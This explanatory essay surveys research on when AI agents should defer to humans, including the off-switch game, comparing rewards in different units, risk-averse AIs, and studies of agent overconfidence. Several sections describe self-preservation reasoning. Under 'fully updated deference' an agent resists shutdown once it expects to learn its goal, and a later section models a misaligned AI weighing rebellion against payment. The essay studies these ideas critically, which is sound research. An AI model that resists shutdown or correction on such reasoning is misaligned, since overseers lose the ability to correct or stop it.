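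Suppose a robot can act immediately or wait for a person's approval. The person approves an action worth 10 about 73% of the time and one worth −10 about 27% of the time, and makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot estimates the action's value at 10 with a standard deviation of 30, waiting gains about 6 on average compared with acting immediately. If the standard deviation is 5, waiting loses a little over 2, so the robot should act without waiting.

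A designer could make the robot defer more by exaggerating its uncertainty, but in the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it worse at choosing what to propose. The loss in value was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their inferred preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. But the robot performs worse if its model of what the person cares about is wrong. They suggest that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

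### Why an uncertain agent might not ask

Neth gives two reasons why an agent that is unsure what people prefer might still not defer to them. The first is that it might not value learning. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, because an agent that learns something can still choose what it would have chosen anyway, and it changes its mind only when the evidence favours something else. But the proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, and can learn without changing its options or goals.

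Agents that follow other rules can prefer not to receive information. Neth mentions rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes and rules that use sets of probabilities. In the earlier example with a test and two possible worlds, an agent saw the test pass and ignored what it would have received if the test had failed. It then switched from a plan that guaranteed 0.5 to one that guaranteed only 0.2, so by its own standard it should refuse to look at the result.

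The assumption about updating is also doubtful. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and an advanced agent would know that its own updating might go wrong. Neth argues that any probability of such a failure, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation. Good's proof also assumes that asking doesn't change what the user wants, but it could.

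Designers could respond by not building agents that are sensitive to risk or ambiguity. Neth accepts that this is reasonable, but many people are sensitive to risk or ambiguity themselves and may want their agents to be too.

The second reason is that people's answers can mislead. The assistant may mishear the user, or the user may be lying, perhaps even to themselves. Suppose the answer is wrong with probability ε. In the example with a range of −10 to 90, asking is then worth

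0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Asking is worth less than booking at once, which has a value of 40, when the error rate ε is above about 1.2%. In the first example, where the assistant was much less sure, asking is better until ε reaches about 31%.

Good's theorem still holds here because an agent that defers, unlike one that only learns the answer, has to follow it. At an error rate of 2%, a user who says no is probably still right, but the small chance of a mistake matters more because a good booking is worth so much. Booking after a refusal has an expected value of 2.8, so an assistant that was free to ignore the answer would book anyway.

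Neth says that for any error rate above zero, there is a similar example with a more confident agent, so the problem does not require a rate above 1%, which may seem pessimistic. Designers could make the agent assume that people never mislead it, but this would handicap it in any task that depends on understanding people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Neth also considers the view that an agent is right not to defer when people's answers are unreliable. Not deferring is then acceptable if the agent's prior is sensible. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify the right reward, and specifying the right prior over rewards is presumably just as hard.

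Neth argues that nobody has shown such failures would be rare, and that even one could be too many if the action is irreversible, such as a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. He concludes that strong assumptions allow reassuring proofs but may not fit real agents, and that little can be proved from weaker assumptions that fit more agents.

The hotel figures show that the assistant won't necessarily defer, but also that it may lose little by deferring. At an error rate of 2%, it expects to lose only 0.3 out of 40 by asking. A designer could require it to ask when the expected loss is this small, but it would then ask because of the requirement rather than its uncertainty.

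Other work also finds that deference depends on demanding conditions. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the wider framework in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences while learning what they are. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives examples in which an agent has no incentive to obey a shutdown command because programmers made errors in the set of possible rewards. Carey would prefer a safeguard that works as long as one small, verified part of the system is correct. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if, among other conditions, the agent knows what the person has observed and the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

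### When the agent has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U, the value of the robot's action to that person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, develops this into a general objection. Suppose an agent considers three goals equally likely and starts to pursue the first. When its programmers reach for the off switch, the agent infers that the first goal is wrong and assigns 50% to each of the other two. Pursuing either one scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the expected score is 0.5. The programmers know the right goal but are less capable, and would score 0.6 by pursuing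 it themselves. If these were the only options, the agent would let them switch it off.

But the agent could also avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right, and then pursue it. If finding out lowers the value by 0.1, this option is worth 0.9. Arbital adds that an agent expecting to learn the answer later has a reason to resist shutdown now, so it could stop deferring well before it finishes learning.

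Making the uncertainty permanent doesn't help. If nothing people do is evidence about the right goal, the agent has no reason to defer to them. It will average over the goals it still considers possible and act on the result, as the robot did with the lava. The forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* concludes that an agent's caution comes from expecting to learn more about its goal, not from how uncertain it is.

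An agent that stops deferring to people is most dangerous when its candidate goals are all wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It has a reason to consult people because it is uncertain about the colour. Once they tell it the colour is red, it has no further use for them.

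Rohin Shah, commenting on the forum post, doesn't find the objection very compelling. He argues that if the candidate goals include the right one and the agent interprets human behaviour correctly, it will end up with the right goal. It would then prevent people from switching it off, but it would also be doing what they want. His doubts are about the two conditions, because nobody knows how to guarantee either one.

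In an exchange reported by Astral Codex Ten, Russell defends having AI systems search for human values. A procedure for learning values might be much easier to specify than the values themselves, just as writing a square-root algorithm is much easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees that the procedure is probably simpler, but objects that if it is slightly wrong, the agent will learn the wrong goal and still have no reason to accept shutdown. Russell maintains that the AI would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original paper.

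Shah's and Russell's replies give good reasons to build agents that learn what people want, but they don't provide a safeguard for when the learning goes wrong, which is what an off switch is for. Uncertainty could still be useful for a long time in agents that have a lot to learn and can't easily learn it without people's help.

### Comparing rewards in different units

Averaging over reward hypotheses requires a common unit. Suppose the coding agent has to handle an old file format and thinks the project's owner is equally likely to care about speed or compatibility. In the table, the speed column gives milliseconds saved, and the compatibility column gives the number of customers, in hundreds, who gain or lose access to old files.

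| Option | If the owner wants speed | If the owner wants compatibility | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the format alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove it | 10 | −6 | 2 | −6 |
| Tidy the code that reads it | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Add a converter | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

Removing the format has the highest average. Counting customers in fifties would double every figure in the compatibility column without changing anything about the project or the owner. The average for removing the format would then fall to −1, and the converter would have the highest average, at 2.25.

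The agent can't find the right exchange rate by watching the owner's choices in the ordinary way. An owner who cares only about compatibility makes the same choices whether the agent counts customers in hundreds or fifties. In the off-switch model, the owner's mistakes don't reveal the rate either, even though people usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance of a mistake depends only on U/β, where β now measures how error-prone the person is, so doubling both U and β leaves every prediction the same. An agent that assumes the same β under both hypotheses has therefore assumed an exchange rate.

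Another approach is to rescale each column so that its best and worst entries are one unit apart. Tidying the code then has the highest average. But suppose the agent adds the option of deleting every customer's old files, which scores 0 for speed and −14 for compatibility. This widens the compatibility range from 8 to 16, so the other differences in that column count for half as much. Removing the format now has the highest average, even though the agent would never choose the option that changed the result.

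If the owner never makes mistakes, asking the owner avoids the need for an exchange rate between hypotheses. Asking is then at least as good as acting or doing nothing under every hypothesis, so changing the units can't reverse the result. If the owner can make mistakes, the agent needs an exchange rate to weigh a loss under one hypothesis against a gain under another.

### Averaging, the worst case and a veto

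The best argument for averaging is that it takes probabilities into account. If the agent is 99% sure that the owner wants speed, a far-fetched alternative has little influence unless the stakes under it are very high. The agent can also use averaging to work out when a question is worth asking. If the probabilities and the exchange rate are right, no other rule does better on average. The main drawback is that the agent needs both the probabilities and the exchange rate, and the table shows that the choice of units alone can decide what it does. Averaging also leaves the agent unprotected in the lava example, where its best guess about the value of something nobody mentioned is 0.

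Choosing by the worst case protects against a penalty that the designer forgot, provided that one of the hypotheses includes it. In the table, this rule picks tidying the code. But a single extreme hypothesis can control the decision even if it is very unlikely, and the agent will miss every unexpected reward. The choice also depends on the units. If the agent counted customers in thousands, the worst case would be 0.1 for tidying and 0.2 for the converter, so it would choose the converter.

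As with learned reward scores, the worst case also depends on where each scale starts. Suppose 1,000 customers can open old files now, and the compatibility column lists the total number who could open them under each option rather than the change in that number. Every entry in that column rises by 10. All the averages rise by 5, so their order stays the same, but the worst cases become 0, 4, 2 and 0.5, and the agent removes the format.

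Hadfield-Menell and colleagues deal with this by measuring every reward from a reference point. If that point is the robot's starting state, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The average conditions from training worked best as the reference point in their tests, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

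A third rule is to take an option only if it is at least as good as leaving things alone under every hypothesis. In the table, this rules out removing the format and permits the other options. The rule needs no exchange rate, because multiplying a column by a positive number never turns a gain into a loss. This is a strong argument for the rule when the hypotheses stand for things people actually care about and nobody can say how to trade one against another.

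The veto's main drawback is that it can leave the agent unable to act. If each of 50 hypotheses independently has a 5% chance of ruling out a useful action, the action passes only about 8% of the time. The rule also assumes that leaving things alone is acceptable. When a live service is down, a trivial loss under one hypothesis could block a repair that helps thousands of customers. The agent also still needs another way to choose between the options that pass, such as tidying the code and adding a converter.

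When the agent scores each option relative to doing nothing, the worst-case rule includes this veto, because an option's worst case is below 0 exactly when some hypothesis rates it as worse than doing nothing. The worst-case rule also ranks the remaining options, so unlike the veto, it needs units that are comparable across hypotheses.

### Risk aversion about resources

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources they control themselves, such as money and computing power. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. It knows what each outcome would be worth to it but is uncertain which one it will get. The robot facing lava, by contrast, can predict its route perfectly but doesn't know how its designer would value that route.

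The purpose is to make deals possible with an AI that has turned out to have the wrong goals. Such an AI might try to seize power because it would have little to lose. The proposal is to pay it for cooperating and to train it to value extra money less and less, using the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw),

where w is its wealth in dollars and α sets the degree of risk aversion. Suppose α is 0.01, and the AI gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success and a promised payment a 51% chance of arriving. Utility never exceeds 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × u(payment), which is higher once the payment reaches $394. An AI that valued every dollar equally would want about 98% of what a successful rebellion could win.

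The system would need to be less risk-averse than a designer might first think, because with a much higher α it might prefer a near-certain theft of $10 to a 51% chance of a larger payment. The scheme also fails if an AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. According to the proposal, which discusses possible training methods, the training could have side effects on the AI's character that developers would need to test for.

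This training wouldn't keep a robot out of lava unless the robot's pay depended on avoiding it, and it wouldn't help the coding agent decide what to do about the old file format. *Risk-Averse AIs* even suggests paying such systems in ways that make them neutral about risks to their employer's money, as hedge funds do with traders. It also favors this utility function over rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes. An agent with this function still maximizes expected utility, so Good's theorem applies, and risk aversion alone gives the agent no reason to refuse free information about what people want.

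## How well AI agents predict their own success

An agent needs to estimate its chance of success, whichever rule it follows. In most current agents, the estimate is a percentage the language model writes when asked. Researchers have compared these forecasts with results on many sets of tasks and found that the forecasts are usually too high. The forecasts also do little to distinguish the tasks an agent will complete from the ones it will fail, which is harder to correct than overestimation.

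### Forecasts before any work

Barkan and colleagues, whose coding contracts appeared earlier as a test of risk aversion, ran three experiments. The simplest used 1,140 short Python problems. The researchers showed each problem to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families and asked for the probability that the model would solve it in one attempt, warning that a failure would have severe consequences. Separately, they asked the same models to solve the problems.

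Every model's average forecast was above its actual success rate, though most models were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger Llama and GPT models forecast no better than older ones. Successive Claude models improved, but most were still worse than several of the other models at telling which tasks they would solve. The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning for this test, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its forecast.

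The researchers used the contracts to test how such forecasts affect decisions. An accepted contract earned $1 if the model solved the problem and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers collected 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, then arranged them in all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn $0.50 per contract. The instructions told the models to treat a failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

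GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models earned much more by the end, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their ability to tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones improved only slightly. No model's average forecast of success fell to 50%, although half the contracts were impossible for it.

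Declining more contracts can raise profits without any better discrimination. Since half the contracts are solvable, the average profit per contract is

½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted).

Suppose a model with an AUROC of about 0.60 accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 90% of the unsolvable ones, earning 2.5 cents per contract. If it raises its threshold for accepting contracts until it takes 57% of the solvable ones and 43% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 7 cents per contract. Its forecasts contained some useful information, but they were so high that the model accepted nearly every contract and made little use of that information.

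### Rational choices from inflated probabilities

To find out whether the models' estimates or their choices were at fault, Barkan and colleagues looked for a forecast threshold above which each model accepted and below which it declined. They let the threshold vary with the money the model had made so far. The best-fitting thresholds matched nearly all of each model's decisions.

The thresholds also show how a model weighs gains against losses, because at the threshold it is indifferent between accepting and declining. If a model with no profit yet accepts only above 0.6, then

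0.6 × the value of gaining $1 = 0.4 × the cost of losing $1,

so a lost dollar counts 1.5 times as much as a gained one. All the models were somewhat risk-averse, and all preferred more money to less. Their choices were therefore roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, and they lost money because those probabilities were too high. A developer who wants better decisions from such a model should work on its estimates first.

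The evidence for this is good, but it probably slightly overstates how closely the models' decisions match their forecasts. The models wrote each forecast and decision on the same line, which may have made the two agree more than in ordinary work.

### Forecasts during and after the work

The third experiment tested whether agents forecast their success better once they have started a task. It used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in real software projects. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and gave a new forecast after every call. The ten models included reasoning models such as o1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

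All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' discrimination, or how well their forecasts separated tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, rose at first because their confidence grew quickly on the tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence on the tasks they would fail slowly caught up. Only four of the ten models showed significantly better discrimination in a final forecast, made after submitting the work, than in the forecast after one tool call. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

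*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder tasks. It used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines in four files. One agent attempted each task, and separate agents built on the same model forecast the result. One forecaster saw only the task and the existing code, one saw the finished patch, and one was told to look for bugs in the patch before making its forecast. The table shows the average forecasts, with AUROC in brackets.

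| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

For all three models, forecasts made after the work were slightly worse at distinguishing successes from failures than forecasts made before it. With only 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance; the 95% interval for GPT's 0.62, for example, runs from 0.50 to 0.75. But the overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance.

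Reading a plausible patch can lead an agent to overlook a good reason for doubt. On one task, an agent that saw the code but not the patch gave a 45% chance of success, because the solver would have to know the exact name of a browser setting. The agent that read the patch found its logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. Favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain why models overrate patches in general. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and both models overrated both sets of patches.

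The forecasters could read files but couldn't run the code, so an agent that tests its own patch may know more than they did. In the SWE-bench Verified experiment, however, agents could run commands throughout, and the Sonnet models still became more overconfident.

### Doubt that adds information and doubt that lowers every number

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each attempt. Confidence fell as the work progressed. Claude's fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its actual success rate of 27%. But confidence fell almost equally in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed. Claude's fell slightly more in the successful ones, by 46 points compared with 38, so an agent that stopped after a large drop would have discarded good work at least as often as bad.

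This conflicts with the rising confidence of the Sonnet models in the other study. In that study, the working agent rated its own progress, while in this one another agent read a partial record of the work. The tasks and models also differed, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

Looking for bugs also lowered confidence. To test whether that doubt was informative, the researchers compared how far the forecasts fell for patches that worked and for patches that failed. If both fall by the same amount, the ranking of tasks stays the same and the forecaster has learned nothing about which ones to distrust.

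| Model | Fall on working patches | Fall on failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The instruction to find bugs only lowered GPT's estimates across the board. It seems to have made Gemini's and Claude's estimates more informative, though neither result is statistically significant. In the clearest example, a reviewer gave a patch that added a missing field to a book catalogue's search an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to find bugs gave it 25%, because it correctly noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the results. The extra scrutiny raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

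When doubt only lowers all of an agent's forecasts, a simple formula can do the same with less computation. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that converts forecasts into success rates while preserving their order. Applied to GPT's ordinary forecasts, it reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the forecasts GPT made after looking for bugs. This error is the average gap between the mean forecast and the success rate across groups of similar forecasts.

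A low calibration error doesn't mean that the forecasts are useful, since an agent that gave 35% for every task would have an error of 0 here. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), takes both calibration and discrimination into account, and lower is better. For an agent that always states its true success rate b, a share b of the tasks contributes (1 − b)² and the rest contributes b², so its Brier score is

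b × (1 − b)² + (1 − b) × b² = b × (1 − b).

GPT's forecasts of its own success were less accurate than simply forecasting its average success rate every time. That rate was 35%, so always forecasting 35% would have given a Brier score of 0.23, where lower is better. GPT's forecasts scored 0.33 before the work, 0.40 after it and 0.31 after looking for bugs.

### Smaller and newer models

The same comparison works for a more recent test. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, on tasks done by typing commands in a terminal. Each model forecast its chance of success five times from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged the five forecasts. They estimated the true success rates from up to 32 attempts per task. The table gives the results for the easier of two benchmarks, and its last column applies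 the formula above.

| Model | Success rate | Overconfidence | Brier score | Always stating the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |

GLM-5.2 was better calibrated than the small models, but its forecasts were no better than always predicting the same probability. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Both forecasts may have been based on how hard the task looked in general, without accounting for which model would attempt it.

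*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) supports this interpretation. It asked models to predict their own behaviour on tests of capability, bias, flattery and reward hacking. Frontier models' descriptions of themselves were not detectably more accurate than small models'. When frontier models saw the test items, their predictions fitted the behaviour of smaller models about as well as their own. They seem to base their predictions on how AI assistants usually behave.

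The newest systems are still overconfident. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, engineering problems that take hours, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. An agent could test its work on the cases provided, but its final score came from hidden ones. Scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, and the models overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points on average. They apparently allowed for little or none of the drop, although engineers expect a design to do worse on conditions it wasn't tuned for.

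Part of this overconfidence may come from the choice of tasks. Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a frontier agent already came within a third of the estimated ceiling. A model that forecasts a 75% chance of success on every task will look overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. But task difficulty can't fully explain the overconfidence, because GLM-5.2 overestimated itself even on a benchmark where it succeeded nearly three quarters of the time.

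*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) also found that reasoning models almost never gave up on problems they couldn't solve, regardless of model size. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 expressed doubt without prompting, and it did so in fewer than 1% of cases. The model gpt-oss-120b didn't decline even when its instructions encouraged it to admit ignorance.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long a task would take them, and the forecasts were mostly too long, whereas people tend to underestimate. An agent can therefore overrate its chance of finishing a task while overestimating the time it needs. A general instruction to be more cautious would improve the first forecast but worsen the second.

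### Training an agent to predict failure

All of these models gave forecasts that nobody had specifically trained. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state with every action its chance of eventually completing the task. The main tests used ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks mentioned earlier. If c is the stated probability and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the agent earned a reward of

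1 − (c − Y)²

for each forecast, in addition to its reward for completing the task. When the true chance is p, the average of (c − Y)² is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The agent can't change the first term, so it earns most by stating c = p. For a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest 0.2 earns 0.84 on average, while a boastful 0.9 earns 0.35.

Several versions of this training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without making the agent worse at the tasks. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came simply from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. The average forecast fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the share of all steps that belonged to successful attempts, which was only about 6%.

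Discrimination is harder to measure in a long task, because an agent can seem to predict failure just by noticing that it is taking a long time. The agent Hathidara tested completed about 20% of its attempts, but these made up only 6% of the steps, so they were on average about a quarter as long as the failures. A late step therefore almost always belongs to a failure. Hathidara compared the agent with a baseline that uses only the step number and scores each later step lower. Over all steps, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the untrained agent, and it did at least as well as every trained version.

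A study claiming that an agent can foresee failure should therefore show that the agent's forecasts beat this baseline, or compare forecasts made at the same point. In the first three steps, where the baseline scores 0.50, training raised the agent's AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The AUROC of a control version, trained only to write its forecasts in the right format, barely changed. At the first step, before the agent had seen any result of its actions, training raised AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

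This improvement came from recognizing hard tasks. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the agent's early AUROC showed no clear change, at 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it. The trained agent could help decide whether to start a task or hand it over, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether to abandon an attempt and try the same task again. In a second simulated environment, early forecasts did get better at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, but Hathidara couldn't show that the calibration reward caused this.

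Successful attempts may be easier to tell from failed ones once they are finished. Suvarna and colleagues collected 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and asked models to pick the most promising one from the record of commands and outputs. A random pick succeeded 42% of the time, Qwen's own pick 54% and GLM-5.2's pick 65%, while a perfect judge would have reached 85%. The records often included the results of tests the agent had run, which may explain why these judges did better than the reviewers in Kaddour's study, who had only a patch and the code to read.

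### What an inflated forecast costs

Suppose an agent gains 1 for completing a task and loses 1 for failing, so that an attempt pays when its chance of success is above 0.5. An agent that believes its chance is 73%, the average GPT forecast after the work, expects to gain

0.73 × 1 − 0.27 × 1 = 0.46

per task. With a true rate of 35%, it actually gets 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30. Over a hundred tasks it expects to make 46 and loses 30.

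A track record can correct this. After 35 successes in 100 tasks, a controller that uses the record instead of the forecast will decline such tasks and stop losing. It can also start from the forecast and let results gradually replace it, as in the earlier section on priors. If the forecast of 73% counts as much as ten attempts, and the agent then succeeds 35% of the time, the controller's estimate falls below 0.5 after 16 tasks, by which point it has lost about 5. If the forecast counts as much as a hundred attempts, this takes 154 tasks and the controller loses about 46.

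Subtracting a model's average overconfidence from its forecasts works best when the bias is steady. In Suvarna's study, overconfidence was only 2 to 3 points greater on the harder benchmark than on the easier one, so subtracting each model's average error on one benchmark would have removed nearly all of its bias on the other. Each model needs its own correction, because the biases in that study ranged from 13 to 41 points. It also seems better to apply the correction outside the model, since GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts when shown its own failures.

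### What a track record can't supply

An agent that declines every task neither loses nor earns anything, although it could have completed 35 of the hundred. To earn anything, it has to identify some tasks it is more likely than not to complete. The next table shows how much this depends on discrimination. It assumes the agent has fully corrected its bias and that its scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of the same width.

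| AUROC | Share of tasks attempted | Gain over 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.58 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 0.64 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 0.86 | 30% | 14.5 |
| 1.00 | 35% | 35 |

GPT's forecasts after the work have an AUROC of 0.58. At that level, correcting their bias saves the agent 30, and using them to pick tasks adds almost nothing. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so no adjustment that preserves the order can raise it. To raise it, the agent needs new information about the individual task.

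A more detailed record can help separate likely successes from likely failures. In the running example, splitting the 100 old bugs into easy and hard ones, instead of using one overall success rate, raised AUROC from 0.5 to 0.81. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a more specific method, which retrieves past experience for each new case and estimates confidence from it. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps where failed attempts often show no obvious errors, the method separated successes from failures with an average score of 0.86 across four models, compared with 0.72 for the models' stated confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, it also beat a verifier trained for the purpose. The estimates were made after each attempt, so they can help an agent decide whether to submit its work but not whether to begin. The method also needs past cases that resemble the new one.

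The model's internal activity may also help predict whether an agent will succeed. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) trains a simple classifier on the internal representations of small coding models when they choose an action. The classifier ranks attempts by how likely they are to succeed, and Platt scaling then turns its scores into probabilities. Using both steps makes sense because scores can rank attempts well without being accurate probabilities. An operator needs access to the model's internals to use this method.

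### Why a safety margin doesn't remove the bias

The lower confidence bounds described earlier protect an agent against a lucky run of results, but they don't correct overconfident forecasts. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 0.35, but it asks itself for a forecast 100 times and gets an average of 0.73. Subtracting Hoeffding's 95% penalty of 0.12 leaves a lower bound of 0.61. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the agent attempts every task and loses an average of 0.30 on each. Asking 10,000 times shrinks the penalty to 0.012 and raises the bound to 0.72, even further from the true rate, because the extra forecasts only make the estimate of the agent's average forecast more precise.

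The same penalty works properly when applied to recorded outcomes. With 35 successes in 100 attempts, the lower bound is 0.35 − 0.12 = 0.23, and the agent declines. Using the record has already corrected the estimate, so the penalty only has to allow for the limited number of attempts.

A developer could subtract a much larger margin to match the known bias. Subtracting 0.38 from every GPT forecast would lower the average to the true rate. But this corrects for bias, so its size has to come from checked results, whereas a sampling margin depends only on the number of results and the chosen confidence level. Subtracting the same amount from every forecast would also leave the order of the tasks unchanged.

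Using the more pessimistic of two forecasts can worsen the ranking of tasks by their chance of success. Kaddour and colleagues combined forecasts made before and after the work. For GPT, taking the lower of the two reduced the average forecast to 64%, with an AUROC of 0.57, while taking the higher raised it to 79%, with an AUROC of 0.68. Claude showed the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.54 for the lower forecast and 0.65 for the higher. The lower forecasts were closer to the true success rate but no better at identifying the tasks that would fail. The sample is too small to recommend using the higher forecast.

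## When an unverified evaluation justifies reliance

Recorded outcomes can correct an overconfident forecast, but an agent often has to decide before any exist. Suppose a reviewing model gives the coding agent's patch a 0.9 chance of being correct. That part of the code has no tests, the engineer is away, and nobody has compared the reviewer's scores with how the patches turned out. The score is an unverified evaluation, and the agent needs a reason to rely on it other than the score itself.

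### A method that certifies itself

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* retells philosopher Jonathan Vogel's 2000 example of Roxanne, who does not know whether her car's fuel gauge works. Whenever she looks at the gauge, she believes its reading and then notes that the reading matches the fuel level. After many days she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never measured the fuel any other way. Using a method's own outputs to certify the method is called bootstrapping.

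Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Because Roxanne's gauge works, reliabilism counts each of her beliefs about the tank as justified, and the rest of her reasoning is ordinary induction. *Bootstrap and rollback* (Kallestrup, 2012) describes the wider problem that Vogel and Stewart Cohen raised. If a source can give someone knowledge before they know that the source is reliable, they seem able to use that knowledge to prove its reliability without checking it independently.

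Roxanne's test, which checks a source against its own outputs, gives no evidence that the source is reliable. Suppose a coding agent thinks its reviewer is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or only 50% of the time. It collects 100 verdicts, uses the same verdicts as the answer key, and finds 100 agreements. Either reviewer would be certain to produce that result, so by Bayes' rule the odds don't change. Now suppose the engineer checks ten verdicts and finds nine of them right. That result is about 40 times as likely from the 90% reviewer, so the probability that the agent has that reviewer rises from 0.50 to 0.98.

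Philosophers disagree about how much self-testing to forbid. Kallestrup argues that recent attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge fail. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) argue that a proposed blanket ban on this type of reasoning goes too far and that fairly modest restrictions are enough. The calculation suggests one restriction, which is to count a test only if the method could have failed it. For example, the agent could rename the variables in each of 100 patches and ask the reviewer for a second verdict. If 20 verdicts change, at least 20 of the 200 are wrong, so the reviewer is right at most 90% of the time on these patches. But consistent verdicts don't show that a reviewer is accurate, since one that approved everything would pass the test perfectly.

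Bootstrapping can also make an agent underrate others. Suppose the agent and the reviewer each judge 100 patches as correct or faulty, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 32 patches, and each will be wrong on about 16 of those. If the agent treats its own verdicts as correct, it will blame all 32 disagreements on the reviewer and rate the reviewer at 68% and itself at 100%. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, considers it absurd that anyone could reasonably come to think themselves superior in this way. He uses this to argue for the equal weight view, under which someone who considers an adviser their equal should give the adviser's conclusion as much weight as their own.

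### Trust that nobody can prove

If an agent had to establish the reliability of every source before using it, it could never start, because checking each source would require another source that also had to be checked first.

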